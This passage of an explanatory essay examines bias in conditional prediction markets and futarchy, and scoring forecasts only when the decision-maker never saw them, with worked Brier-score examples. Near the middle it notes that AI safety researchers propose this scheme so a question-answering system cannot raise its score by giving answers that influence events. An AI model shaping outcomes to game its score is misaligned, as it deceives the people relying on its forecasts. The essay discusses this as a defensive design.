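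In the example, a trader who pays 61 cents for coin B and thereby puts it in the lead expects to gain about 10 cents, because there is still an even chance that the reveal will come before the close. This also counts against a defence of the markets by the commenter So8res, who argued that nobody should push an option into first place unless they believe it is worth its price in its own right, so the winner will be a sound choice even though prices may be wrong for options that are unlikely to win. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows they are making the last bid has no reason to bet on future information. Even that trader may want to steer the decision, as the last trader in the solar and wind market did.

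In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions of the coin game. He blames the bias on information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides, and he advises avoiding that order. If the time of the decision is uncertain, the organiser can hold a new market just before each possible decision, with the options of flipping A, flipping B or waiting. A bet on B then stands only if the organiser flips B at that moment, so nobody can profit from what the organiser may reveal later.

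Hanson's conditions are demanding, but a company that measures prices over a short, announced period and then follows them comes close to meeting them. A government that consults market prices, holds private briefings and decides a month later does not, and its prices have the same weakness as the hospital's unweighted records. The bias only requires that traders expect the decision-maker to learn something relevant before deciding, and many real decision-makers do. It does not require the known odds and scheduled revelation that lead the Manifold article to call the coin game contrived.

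Changing the payouts can't solve the problem either. Dynomight proves this for a market that cancels all bets if the final price falls below some threshold. As with the firm's idle campaign, no payout can distinguish beliefs that differ only about cases where the market cancels the bets.

Randomizing some decisions can help, depending on how it is done. Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise adopt, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They would, because if the market approves half of all proposals, random rejections make up less than 5 percent of all rejections, and a bet conditional on rejection still mostly concerns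 proposals that failed on their merits. In an older proposal of Hanson's, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to decide on the policy. Traders can bet on what would happen in that case, which avoids the problem because the coin toss gives no information about the decision-maker's reasons.

Manifold users also used market prices to choose moves in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors, which the market won 4–3. The opponent had to commit to each move before trading began, so no hidden information remained that could influence the decision afterwards. The score is no evidence of skill, since picking moves at random would win half of such matches.

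### Forecasts scored only when nobody has seen them

Instead of reweighting old records, a principal can create the comparison she wants by sometimes not reading the forecast. Recall the health authority that intervenes if the forecast of a severe wave is above 0.5. The wave has probability 0.25 with the intervention and 0.8 without it, so no published forecast is correct. Suppose that a lottery withholds one forecast in ten, that the authority does nothing when it receives no forecast, and that the forecaster gets a Brier score only for the withheld ones. The expected score is

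0.1 × [−(f − 0.8)² − 0.16],

which peaks at f = 0.8. The forecaster can't influence any wave that counts towards the score, and the honest answer exists even though the original question had none.

When the authority does see the forecast of 0.8, it intervenes, and the wave occurs with probability 0.25. Over 1,000 weeks, about 80 of the 100 withheld forecasts precede a wave, compared with about 225 of the 900 published ones. An auditor who looked only at published forecasts would see waves follow 80 percent forecasts only 25 percent of the time and would calculate an average Brier score of −0.49. Yet the forecaster has done what the scoring rule rewards. The score is strictly proper for the outcome when the forecast is withheld and improper for the outcome after publication. AI safety researchers have proposed this arrangement for question-answering systems, so that a system can't improve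 its score by choosing answers that influence events.

The forecast describes the risk in weeks when the authority receives no forecast, which may differ from the risk when it does not intervene. If the authority has other advisers and intervenes in 40 percent of those weeks, the best report becomes 0.58. An authority that read this as the risk without intervention would underestimate that risk.

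The probability of withholding a forecast must also not depend on the forecast itself. Suppose the forecaster receives 1 plus the Brier score for each withheld forecast and nothing for the others, and the authority withholds 10 percent of forecasts up to 0.5 but only 2 percent of higher ones. If the forecaster believes the risk is 0.8, forecasting 0.8 earns 0.02 × 0.84, or about 0.017 on average, while forecasting 0.5 earns 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to understate the risk. The authority can correct this by dividing each payment by the probability that it would withhold that forecast.

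In the example, because some forecasts are withheld, the authority fails to intervene in 100 of 1,000 weeks, which leads to about 55 additional severe waves compared with reading every forecast. The authority can withhold forecasts less often without changing the forecaster's best report, but the forecaster's average reward for accuracy shrinks in proportion.

A perfect forecast of 0.8 doesn't show how much the intervention would help. The forecaster could add a second number for the risk with the intervention, but the authority never intervenes in the weeks that count, so the score can't reward the correct value of 0.25. The authority would have to intervene in some of those weeks, chosen at random, to test the second number.
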